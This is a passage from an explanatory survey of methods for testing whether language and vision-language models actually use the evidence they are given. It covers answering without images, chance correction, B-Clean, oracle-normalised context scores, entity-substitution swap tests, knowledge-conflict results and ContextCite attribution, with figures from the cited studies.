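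Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question, and when it assumes that an image is present, it draws on hidden patterns that it otherwise leaves unused. That may be true, but the instruction to guess changed more than whether the model assumed it had an image. It also required a written reason for the choice, and it followed a system prompt that still referred to the image, so the model received contradictory directions. The comparison covers one model and one wording, and wording can strongly affect how models answer without an image. In *Hearsay*, a Claude model asked about a missing picture of a "skin mole" diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time, but it always declined when the prompt used "skin lesion" instead.

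Whatever the explanation, the result matters to people who write benchmarks. They often screen out questions that don't need their image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. If models do better when they aren't told, this screening will miss many questions that they can answer without the image. Not telling the model is also closer to what happens when a patient's upload fails and the software sends the question anyway.

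### Correcting for chance

The mirage score is easy to misread because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical images. Suppose a model scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them, scoring about 50%. Its mirage score will be about 71% (50/70), even though it has no useful prior knowledge.

The usual correction subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, c, from both scores:

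corrected share = (accuracy without images − c) ÷ (accuracy with images − c)

MicroVQA has 1,042 questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8%) correctly without the images and scored 61.5% with them, so its mirage score is 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or 0.71. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having five options, which puts chance accuracy, c, at 20%. Subtracting c from both scores gives a corrected share of 23.8 ÷ 41.5, or 0.57.

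The table shows the same correction for all nine model-benchmark combinations for which Asadi and colleagues give exact counts. Following their descriptions of the benchmarks, the correction uses five answer options for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM (a benchmark of expert medical questions) and four for MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
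| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
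| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The corrected shares are still large, though well below the headline figure of 70% to 80%. Every model did much better than chance without the images, including on MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve. The newest model, Gemini-3-Pro, depended most on the images on these benchmarks.

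The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro scores 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gains 36.7 points with them. Its gain is also larger than its accuracy without images on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts come from the paper's account of a later step, so they may belong to a separate run.

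Chance correction has its own weakness because it assumes that a model with no useful knowledge picks evenly among the options. A model that declines to answer or tends to pick a plausible wrong option scores below chance. Kołos and colleagues avoid this problem for multiple-choice questions by rotating the options, so that models rarely succeed by luck and almost no correction is needed. On that measure, GPT-5.4 scored 62.5% with the pictures and 24.0% without them, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 61.3% and 4.4%.

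### B-Clean and the questions that remain

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for making existing benchmarks fairer tests of vision. Each model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The testers delete every question that any model answered correctly, then compare the models on the remaining questions with images. An optional further step trains a text-only model to find more questions to delete. With the three models in the table, B-Clean removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro.

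Luck alone would cause many of these deletions. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a perfect benchmark on which no model could do better than guess. The real proportions are much higher, so the models were using clues in the text, but a deleted question is not necessarily flawed. The problem grows with each model added. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to five models in an exploratory check. The rule flagged 61.0% of the paper's multiple-choice questions, while uniform guessing would have flagged 69.9%.

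The surviving questions are also a biased sample, because all three models got every one of them wrong when given only the text. Questions whose wording suggests a wrong option are especially likely to survive, and the same wording can mislead a model that also has the image. GPT-5.1, given the images, scored 15.4% on the 240 MicroVQA questions that survived. That is about 37 correct answers, when random guessing would give about 48. The selection explains much of this low score, so the score alone doesn't show that the model is bad at interpreting images.

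The 20% expected from guessing is the wrong standard for these questions. A model that ignored the images and repeated its blind answers would score zero, because B-Clean kept only questions the model had answered incorrectly without them. B-Clean also discards possible evidence that models use the images. GPT-5.1 answered about 75% of the 802 deleted questions correctly when it had the images, and it may have relied on the image for many of them.

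Asadi and colleagues warn that the scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. The effect of cleaning also varies widely between benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 63.5% to 22.1% on MicroVQA but barely changed on MMMU-Pro (68.0% before and 68.2% after).

### Newer models

Later studies mostly extend *Mirage* and do not dispute it, but they find that models keep a smaller share of their correct answers without the images on newer benchmarks. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory data such as spectra and microscope images, after removing or revising questions that could be answered from the text alone. Removing the images lowered every model's accuracy, by 14.5 percentage points on average, and the models together kept 59% of their correct answers. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues,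 2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy fell from about 45% to 20% without the images on the 627 hardest questions in a set of Korean examinations. Both studies used models to help filter their questions, which may account for part of the difference from *Mirage*.

Han and colleagues also counted how often each model declined to answer because the image was missing. Results for some models show why blind accuracy is hard to interpret without this count.

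| Model | With images | Without images | Withheld an answer because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were about equally accurate with the images. Without them, Gemini kept 57% of its accuracy and GPT-6 Astra kept 37%. GPT-6 Astra's blind score was low largely because it declined almost half the questions, each of which counted as wrong, so the gap is weaker evidence than it appears that GPT-6 Astra depends more on the images. Declining is also what a user would want when an image is missing. On the questions it answered, GPT-6 Astra was right about 38% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini. This doesn't show that it had more prior knowledge, because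 it may have chosen to answer the easier questions. B-Clean would treat all the declined questions as ones that the model could not have answered from the text.

Intern-S1 Pro kept 96% of its accuracy without the images, the highest share in the table. Its accuracy with them was only 16.3%, so the ratio reflects its weakness on these questions more than any special reliance on text. Refusals can also distort the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the questions when it had the images, and Han and colleagues counted those refusals as wrong, so the model's fall from 30.6% to 20.9% understates how much the images could have contributed.

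How much answers depend on the images also varies by domain. Ahmed and colleagues measured models' accuracy without the images on questions in ten domains, including X-rays, documents and video. The accuracy gained from seeing the images ranged from 1.2 percentage points in one domain to 77.3 in another, so a single average would not describe either domain.

### Four conditions for text

A comparison of two conditions shows how much the evidence added, but not how much it could have added. If a model improves by only ten points when it gets a long report, the report may have contained little of use, or the model may have failed to find what was there. Xia separates these possibilities by giving a model the same questions in four conditions:

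- no evidence, only the question
- full context, the whole long input with relevant and irrelevant passages
- retrieved evidence, a few passages chosen by a search step
- oracle evidence, only the passages that annotators marked as necessary

The normalised score, which Xia calls ONCU (oracle-reference normalised context utilisation), is the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves. If S is the model's score in each condition:

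ONCU = (S with the tested input − S with no evidence) ÷ (S with oracle evidence − S with no evidence)

Subtracting the no-evidence score removes lucky guesses along with prior knowledge, so no separate correction for chance is needed. For example, on 200 HotpotQA questions, the small open model Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 score of 0.241 with no evidence and 0.767 with oracle evidence, a possible gain of 0.526. With the full context it scored 0.733, a gain of 0.492, or 94% of the possible gain. With retrieved passages it scored 0.590, a gain of 0.349, or 66%.

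Xia's published figures for this model are slightly lower, 0.906 and 0.639. He groups the questions by type, calculates the ratio for each group, limits it to between 0 and 1, and averages the results. The limits matter because oracle evidence does not guarantee the highest possible score. The full text may contain a helpful sentence that the annotators did not mark, and the unrestricted ratio can then exceed 1.

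Xia ran the protocol on five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, collecting 18,000 answers. On artificial documents, whose facts no model could have memorised, scores without evidence were close to zero. In the three models of the main comparison, ONCU was between 0.52 and 0.58 for the full context and between 0.84 and 0.99 for retrieved passages. The models could use the evidence when given the retrieved passages but often missed it in a long document. On HotpotQA, ONCU was higher for the full context, at 0.72 to 0.91, than for retrieved passages, at 0.54 to 0.64. This is probably because the search step, which kept only three chunks of text, often left out a fact the question required. A stronger search that kept sixteen chunks raised Qwen2.5-14B's score for retrieved passages from 0.639 to 0.736, still below its score for the full context.

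In the artificial documents, Qwen2.5-14B's full-context score fell from 0.999 to 0.163 as length grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At the longest length, it scored 1.000 if the evidence was in the last tenth of the document and below 0.06 if it was anywhere in the first eight tenths. With retrieved passages, it scored 1.000 at every length. An ordinary accuracy score would have recorded the full-context failures, but it could not have shown that the model was able to answer once it was given the right passage. Xia did not test frontier models, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

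The ratio is undefined or meaningless when a model scores no higher with oracle evidence than with no evidence. This happened for Qwen2.5-14B in 9 of the 38 groups of HotpotQA questions, where it scored 0.698 in both conditions. All nine groups consisted of comparison questions. These often name the possible answers, as in asking which of two people was born first, so a model can do well without evidence by choosing one. Xia leaves these groups out of the average and reports how many there were. ONCU therefore covers only groups where oracle evidence raised the score, and readers also need the ordinary scores to judge performance on the whole dataset.

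### When the retrieved text is not enough

Withholding all the evidence is artificial, because in ordinary use a search step usually returns something. The passages may, however, contain only part of what the question requires. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions by whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer them. This judgement depends only on the question and the text, so it can be made before any model has answered and without knowing the right answer.

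They found that models often answered correctly when the text was insufficient. Some of these questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could succeed. In other cases the text was useful, perhaps even necessary, but supplied only one step of the reasoning, and the model presumably supplied the rest from memory. For example, a passage might state who directed a film but not the director's nationality, and a model that already knows the nationality can complete the answer.

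Neither removing the evidence nor ordinary scoring would reveal this mixture. If the model can no longer identify the director once the tester deletes the passage, its original answer counts as dependent on the evidence, and ordinary scoring also marks that answer correct. The tester has to check the passage separately to find that a reader could not confirm the answer from it. When the text was insufficient, the same models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. A user who sees only a fluent reply with a source attached cannot easily tell those wrong answers from correct ones that the text doesn't fully support.

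### What a small gap leaves open

A model may use the evidence it is given even when it could reach the same answers without it. A small gap between accuracy with and without the evidence therefore does not show that the model ignored it. Asadi and colleagues accordingly claim only that it is often impossible to tell from benchmark scores whether models used the images, not that models never use them.

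The difference between two average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without images and 62 with them. The images may have changed only two answers, or they may have corrected 20 and made 18 others wrong. Comparing the answers question by question shows which happened, and can reveal that a model depends heavily on images but often misreads them.

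When a model gives the same answer with and without an image, the comparison can't show whether the model used the image when it had it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats this comparison as only a proxy for image use. For example, a model may answer "pneumonia" with or without the X-ray because the question mentions fever and a cough. The tester can learn more by asking the same question with an X-ray of healthy lungs.

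## Replacing the evidence with evidence for a different answer

Suppose the tester swaps in an X-ray of healthy lungs, and the model that diagnosed pneumonia with or without the original X-ray now answers "no pneumonia". The symptoms in the question still suggest pneumonia, so the new answer must have come from the image.

Swapping the evidence can show that a model uses it, even when the model could have answered without it. This works only if the new evidence points to a specific different answer. Replacing a passage with an unhelpful one, as Jain and Vedam did, can show only that the original passage mattered.

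If the answer changes to match the new evidence, the model read at least the part that changed. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the new evidence, misread it, or read it and rejected it.

### Entity substitution

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced an automatic way to make swaps, now known as entity substitution. The method starts with questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number. Software finds every mention of the answer in the supporting passage and replaces it, usually with a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, it replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917.

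People checked samples of 80 to 100 passages. They judged 84% of these substitutions grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. When they marked the answer in the text, they chose the intended one in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals. Since people sometimes missed the new answer, it is unreasonable to expect a model to follow every substitution.

Longpre and colleagues tested only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They sorted its new answers into original, substitute and other, and calculated:

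memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

The ratio leaves out every "other" answer. A model that gives 10 original answers, 10 substitutes and 80 others scores 0.5, the same as one that gives 50 of each and no others. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) also notes that a model that never knew the original answer will have a low ratio, even though the passage had no memory to override. One remedy is to ask the model the question without a passage, record its answer, and then write a context that contradicts it. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) uses this procedure to study conflicts in code.

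The 2021 experiments mainly used T5, an early language model. After training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, T5 rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. After training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Larger versions relied more on memory. On questions that resembled the training data, the memorisation ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest.

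Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the Natural Questions training data, with the substitute as the correct answer, which increased the number of examples by about a quarter. The table gives percentages before and after this change, with accuracy measured on unaltered passages.

| Test questions | Memorisation ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used in training | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
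| New questions, answers seen in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New questions, new answers | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

Accuracy fell only on the questions used in training, where memorised answers had presumably helped. The gains elsewhere suggest that memorised answers had been getting in the way of reading. The fall in the ratio is less impressive than it looks, because the test passages contained the same kind of substitution as the training passages. (Later methods also use swaps as training data.)

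### Keeping the altered evidence consistent

A random substitute answer often clashes with the rest of the passage, as Taiwan does with 1917. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) makes the clash less obvious by taking substitutes from datasets that record alternative answers to the same questions.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaces everything in a text that could prompt a memory of it. The researchers turned 100 Wikipedia introductions into templates, with a labelled placeholder for each name, date and number, and wrote rules that any replacements must satisfy. If a text reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in order, and lifespans must be realistic. A model invented names, and the researchers checked Wikipedia and the web to make sure they did not exist.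 Fifteen people reviewed the templates, rules and questions over about 200 hours and corrected almost half of the question-answer pairs that a model had drafted.

Each text has 12 questions and ten fictitious versions. All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. Most invented names don't contradict anything a model knows, so the small drop in accuracy measures how much familiar material helps. Models did worst when the text mixed real and invented details. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced items rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share rose further.

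The errors rarely came from simple recall. On questions that required reasoning, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers matched the answer for the real text. Counting every failure after a swap as a memorised answer would therefore misclassify nearly all of these errors.

With images, the tester can swap the image for another or edit it. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested models on 1,469 altered images that break a familiar expectation, such as a bird with the wrong number of wings. For brain scans, they copied the tumour region from one type of MRI image into another type of image of the same slice, so the tumour no longer matched the surrounding tissue. The unaltered images show whether a model can answer the questions at all.

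GPT-5 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly with the original pictures and 46.7% with the altered ones. In 51.3% of cases, it described what is usually true instead of what the altered picture showed. Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same results with the altered pictures (46.6% and 51.0%). The main prompts stated the usual expectation before the question, so these rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Some errors were also failures to see the change. Adding an enlarged view of the relevant area raised Claude's accuracy by 11.8 percentage points. Sun, Tu and colleagues warn that some edits may have left visible traces. Both models date from 2025.

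A model might also change its answer merely because something in the picture looks different. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) controls for this in a counting task. The experimenters recolour objects in the relevant quarter of the picture in two ways, each of which produces a different correct count. As a control, they recolour an object in another quarter, which leaves the count unchanged. To substitute each altered picture, they replace the model's stored internal representation of the original, not the image file. They also replace that representation with itself, to check that the procedure has no effect of its own. A model that uses the picture should give the new count in each of the first two cases and keep its answer in the others.

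### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the passage now names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the model knows that the capital is Canberra.

| Outcome | Example | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the new evidence | "Sydney" | The model read the altered text and used it |
| Keeps the old answer | "Canberra" | It ignored, misread or disbelieved the text |
| Abstains | "I can't tell" | It noticed a conflict, or did not find an answer |
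| Gives a third answer | "Melbourne" | The edit confused it, or it guessed |

Many studies combine the last two outcomes, which can hide a large share of the responses. In one test in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, DeepSeek V3 gave neither the old answer nor the new one 25.5% of the time, often by hedging, while the other four models did so 0.7% to 5.9% of the time. Yes-or-no questions don't allow a third answer, and a model that guesses at random on them will appear to follow the evidence half the time.

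Automatic scoring also introduces errors. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 answers scored as "other" after same-type substitutions. A fifth were the original or substitute answer in slightly different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". In almost half, the model had invented an answer not in the passage.

Using a second model as the scorer avoids the problem of wording, but the scorer has prior knowledge too. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a test passage that recommends motor oil and sandpaper for toothache. Asked whether people can treat a toothache at home, a model repeated the passage's advice. The expected answer, based on the passage, was yes, but GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and a human grader was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between two humans, on a scale that corrects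 for chance and has a maximum of 1. A scorer that grades answers on whether they are true, rather than whether they follow the document, will make models look less responsive to swaps than they are.

### How often recent models follow a contradicting document

Recent models follow a short contradicting text far more often than T5 did. *Three Regimes* (May 2026) put a sentence with a wrong answer before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

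In some of these cases, the models did not know the original answer, so the false sentence did not contradict anything they knew. Without the sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%. But lack of knowledge can't explain the result. In a variant where the prompt also told the model what it had answered before, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when its earlier answer had been right and 98.3% when it had been wrong.

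Models resist a false sentence more when they have already given their own answer in the conversation. When the sentence came after that answer, as a "new source" that disagreed, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. In this version of the test, Claude followed the false sentence on 95.3% of questions about the most obscure subjects but 71.7% of those about the best known.

*Three Regimes* attributes the contrast with the 2021 results largely to how the replacement text is written. Entity substitution changes a name but leaves surrounding details that still fit the original answer, whereas a fluent passage written for the new answer has no such mismatch. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on comparing earlier studies that also differed in the models they used. The experiments in *Three Regimes* use only single assertive sentences and never vary how well the text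 fits together.

### Reversing the results of 250 cancer trials

Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, used both withholding and swapping on the same set of real documents. The study covers 250 randomised trials of cancer treatments, published in seven major medical journals between 2005 and 2023. Each trial compared two groups of patients and had one primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to test. Models had to reply "positive" if the trial had met that endpoint and "negative" if it had not. Annotators judged 146 trials positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would score 58.4%.

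Windisch first gave the models the title and abstract, then only the title, and then only the DOI, a code that identifies a publication but contains almost no information about its content. For the swap, he reversed the reported result with as few changes as possible. If the abstract said that the treatment had met its endpoint, he changed it to say that it had not, or the reverse. He had to edit the results and conclusions of every abstract, but only 13 titles and four methods sections. In the last condition, he added the trial's real DOI to the altered text, in case it led the model to recall the true result.

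| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and altered abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Title, altered abstract and real DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The first three rows give accuracy against the true result. The last two give accuracy against the reversed result, which is how often the model followed the altered text.

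Swapping the abstract can reveal that a model uses it even when removing it has little effect, and Gemini is the clearest example. Its accuracy fell by only eight points without the abstract, because it could often infer the result from the title. But when the abstract reported the opposite result, Gemini's answer agreed with the abstract 98% of the time.

The title-only scores measure more than memory, because some titles report the result and others contain hints. The DOI is a better test of recall, and the scores from it provide little evidence that the models recall the results. For Gemini and Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 69%, which includes the 58.4% that a model would get by always answering "positive". GPT-5.2 did slightly better than that, but Windisch notes that a DOI can also reveal the journal and year, which may correlate with positive results.

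Claude gave the new answer for 99% of the trials whose results had been changed from positive to negative, but for only 92% of those changed from negative to positive. Adding the real DOI lowered the 92% to 90%. Claude may have recalled some of the original negative results, or the edited abstracts may still have contained signs of them. The overall effect of the DOI was about one percentage point for Gemini and Claude, or two to three trials, so it could easily be chance.

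GPT-5.2 scored higher on the altered abstracts than on the real ones, possibly because the edits stated the outcome more plainly. Real abstracts do not always identify the primary endpoint, and Windisch acknowledges that editing may introduce unnatural phrasing that models can exploit. The experiment therefore shows that these models follow a clearly stated result, but it is weaker evidence of how they handle subtle or incomplete reports. The models also could not abstain because the only valid replies were "positive" and "negative".

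### When the altered evidence is dangerous

The main objection to swap tests is that they reward a model for basing its answers on false documents. Developers who favor models that follow altered evidence more often may choose the ones most easily misled by misinformation.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how far this obedience goes in medicine. They took 203 questions from systematic reviews, each asking whether a treatment led to a higher, lower or similar outcome than an alternative. They supplied the relevant trial reports, about two per question on average. They then replaced the treatment in both the question and the reports with one of four things:

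- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment for a different condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illicit substance, such as mustard gas or heroin

In one of the resulting reports, 80% of patients in the "ladder" group had started HIV treatment after 12 months, compared with 72% under standard care. Another model made the replacements. The researchers inspected 50 samples of each kind and all the toxic cases, and removed three in which that model had refused to write the text.

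Unlike an ordinary swap, this one leaves the reported outcome unchanged and replaces the treatment with an absurd one. Mo and colleagues define the evidence adherence rate as the share of responses that match the reviewers' conclusion about the real treatment. If the reviewers concluded that the real treatment group did better, a model adheres by reporting that the "ladder" group did better.

Across nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adherence rate stayed largely the same when the treatment was absurd or dangerous. In one subset of the outputs, it was between 0.40 and 0.60 for every kind of replacement. The rate depends partly on how hard the questions are, so the small size of the drop is more informative than the level. When Mo and colleagues told the models to be sceptical and to question whether the claims were plausible, each model's share of "uncertain" answers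 was on average less than 0.13 higher with the replaced treatments than with the real ones.

With the evidence present, up to 80% of responses about toxic substances showed no sign that the model had noticed anything wrong. A check of 1,600 responses found no refusals. Some models explained the problem away, including one that suggested "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. When another model flagged the implausible evidence, two small models became slightly more cautious but still tended to accept it.

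The adherence rate is a flawed measure of gullibility because the reviewers concluded "no difference" for 46% of the questions, and that is also a reasonable guess when the treatment is a bowling ball. But this can't account for the overall pattern, because models adhered less and were uncertain more often when they saw the altered question without the reports. Following the reports is sensible when the treatment is a made-up word like "blirbex", since a reader has no reason to doubt that it is a new drug, but the models treated mustard gas in much the same way.

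### Asking what the document says

One reply to the objection is that the test can ask what the document says rather than what is true. If a passage names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the correct answer to "According to this passage, what is the capital of Australia?" is "Sydney", and a model can give that answer without endorsing it.

*Three Regimes* shows how much the prompt's wording affects whether models follow a false sentence in a document. On 100 of the questions, one prompt told the models to use only the document, and another told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The false sentence was the same under both prompts. The table gives the share of answers that followed it, along with the results for all 450 questions when the prompt gave no instruction.

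| Model | No instruction | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 100% | 70.8% |

GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini were evidently able to disregard the false sentence. Their high rates without an instruction therefore came from treating an ordinary prompt as a request to answer from the supplied text. Llama and DeepSeek were much less able to disregard the text.

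Telling the model to use "only the document" makes the correct answer clear, but the test then measures whether the model can answer from a document when told to. A perfect score doesn't show what the model does by default, which a company needs to know if its product sends documents without that instruction. The safest course is to run the swap with the product's own instructions, and to add a version with the explicit instruction to check whether the model can find the new answer at all.

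Explicit instructions do not always work either. Sun, Bai and Dredze told GPT-5.2 to answer only from a passage, and its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower on passages that contradicted its beliefs in an implausible way than on passages that agreed with them. Their test used longer passages and multiple-choice questions, which may explain why the result is much worse than the 100% in *Three Regimes*.

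The questions in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* ask for a conclusion "given these studies", so a model that reports the studies' results is arguably doing what the user requested. This wording doesn't fully resolve the concern about medicine. The models still rarely questioned the evidence when the sceptical prompt asked for more than a summary of the results, and a patient who asks about a treatment also wants to know whether it is safe, however the question is worded.

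### When a model reads the evidence and rejects it

A model can also fail a swap test because it processes the new evidence but keeps its original answer when that evidence is implausible. Longpre and colleagues deliberately made some swaps nonsensical, including one that produced a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. When a name replaced a date or number in the passage, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. It gave the replacement as its answer more often when one kind of name replaced another, such as an organisation replacing a person. The type of replacement would have made no difference if T5 had ignored the passage.

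*Three Regimes* contains similar cases. When given no instruction, Llama 4 Maverick resisted the false sentence more often than the other models. In most of these cases its original answer was right, but in a few the sentence could not have been true. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, a series that began in 2008, to a director who had died decades earlier. Keeping the original answer in such cases does not show that the model read the sentence poorly.

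Comparing plausible and implausible swaps helps to distinguish a model that rejects the evidence from one that ignores it. Sun, Bai and Dredze asked GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge while a passage was present. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its original answer, 33.7% when the passage contradicted that answer plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. A model that ignored the passage would have scored about the same each time. The gap between the last two figures means that the passage's content affected many answers, even though the model kept its original answer in most of the implausible cases.

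Testers can reduce the ambiguity by choosing plausible substitutes, or by using private or invented facts that the model's training gives it no basis to reject. They can also ask for two answers, one based on the document and one based on what the model learned in training, as Sun, Bai and Dredze do in one of their tasks. If the model can answer in free text, its explanation may resolve the ambiguity. In one response that Mo and colleagues quote, the model wrote that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability. Checking only for the article's conclusion would have counted this response as a failure to follow the evidence, although the model had clearly processed the article.

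## Attributing an answer to particular passages

Replacing the evidence can show whether an answer depends on the supplied material. A reader checking an answer based on twenty retrieved articles also needs to know which ones it came from. Context attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the answer. The simplest form, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time and measures how the answer changes. This requires hundreds of runs for an input with hundreds of sentences, and redundant passages get no credit because when one is removed, the others still support the answer.

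### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, delete many passages at once and work out afterwards how much each one mattered. Their method, ContextCite, has five steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset of the sources, keeping each one with probability one half.
3. Give the model the question and only those sources, and record the probability of its original response. The model does not write a new one.
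4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the response's probability from which sources were present. Each source's weight is its attribution score.

The linear model predicts the log-odds of the response, log(p / (1 − p)), because a sum of weights can take any value while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero, which suits the task because a given statement usually depends on only a few sentences. LASSO also needs few runs. In theory, the number grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the response.

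Suppose a model has read a three-sentence memo and answered that the Lisbon office's travel budget for next year is €41,200. Sentence A gives that figure, sentence B gives last year's budget, and sentence C reports that the office has moved. Four random subsets produce these invented results:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "€41,200" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.953 | 3 |
| A and C | 0.881 | 2 |
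| B and C | 0.0067 | −5 |
| C | 0.0025 | −6 |

Adding A to C raises the log-odds from −6 to 2, so A's weight is 8. Adding B to C raises them from −6 to −5, so B's weight is 1. A and B together give 3, so the starting value with no sentences is 3 − 8 − 1 = −6. C alone also gives −6, so its weight is 0. Real results don't fit this neatly, and LASSO would shrink the weights, perhaps reducing B's to zero.

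Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 runs take 32 times as much computation as generating the response. The runs can be done in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every statement in the response. ContextCite also needs only the model's output probabilities, not access to its internal workings.

### Testing the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues check the scores with two tests based on further deletions. The top-k log-probability drop measures the effect of removing the k sources with the highest scores:

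top-k drop = log p(response | all sources) − log p(response | all sources except the top k)

In the memo example, ContextCite ranks A first. Removing A lowers the answer's probability from 0.953 to 0.0067, a drop of 4.96 in log-probability (natural log). A poor method that ranked B first would remove B instead, and the log-probability would drop by only 0.08.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores, not just the highest ones. The tester draws new random subsets of the sources, adds up the scores in each, and measures the probability of the response given each subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and probabilities, so 1 means that both put the subsets in the same order and 0 means that the scores don't predict the order. Users can check whether to trust the scores for a single answer by keeping a few runs out of the fitting and calculating the LDS on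 those runs.

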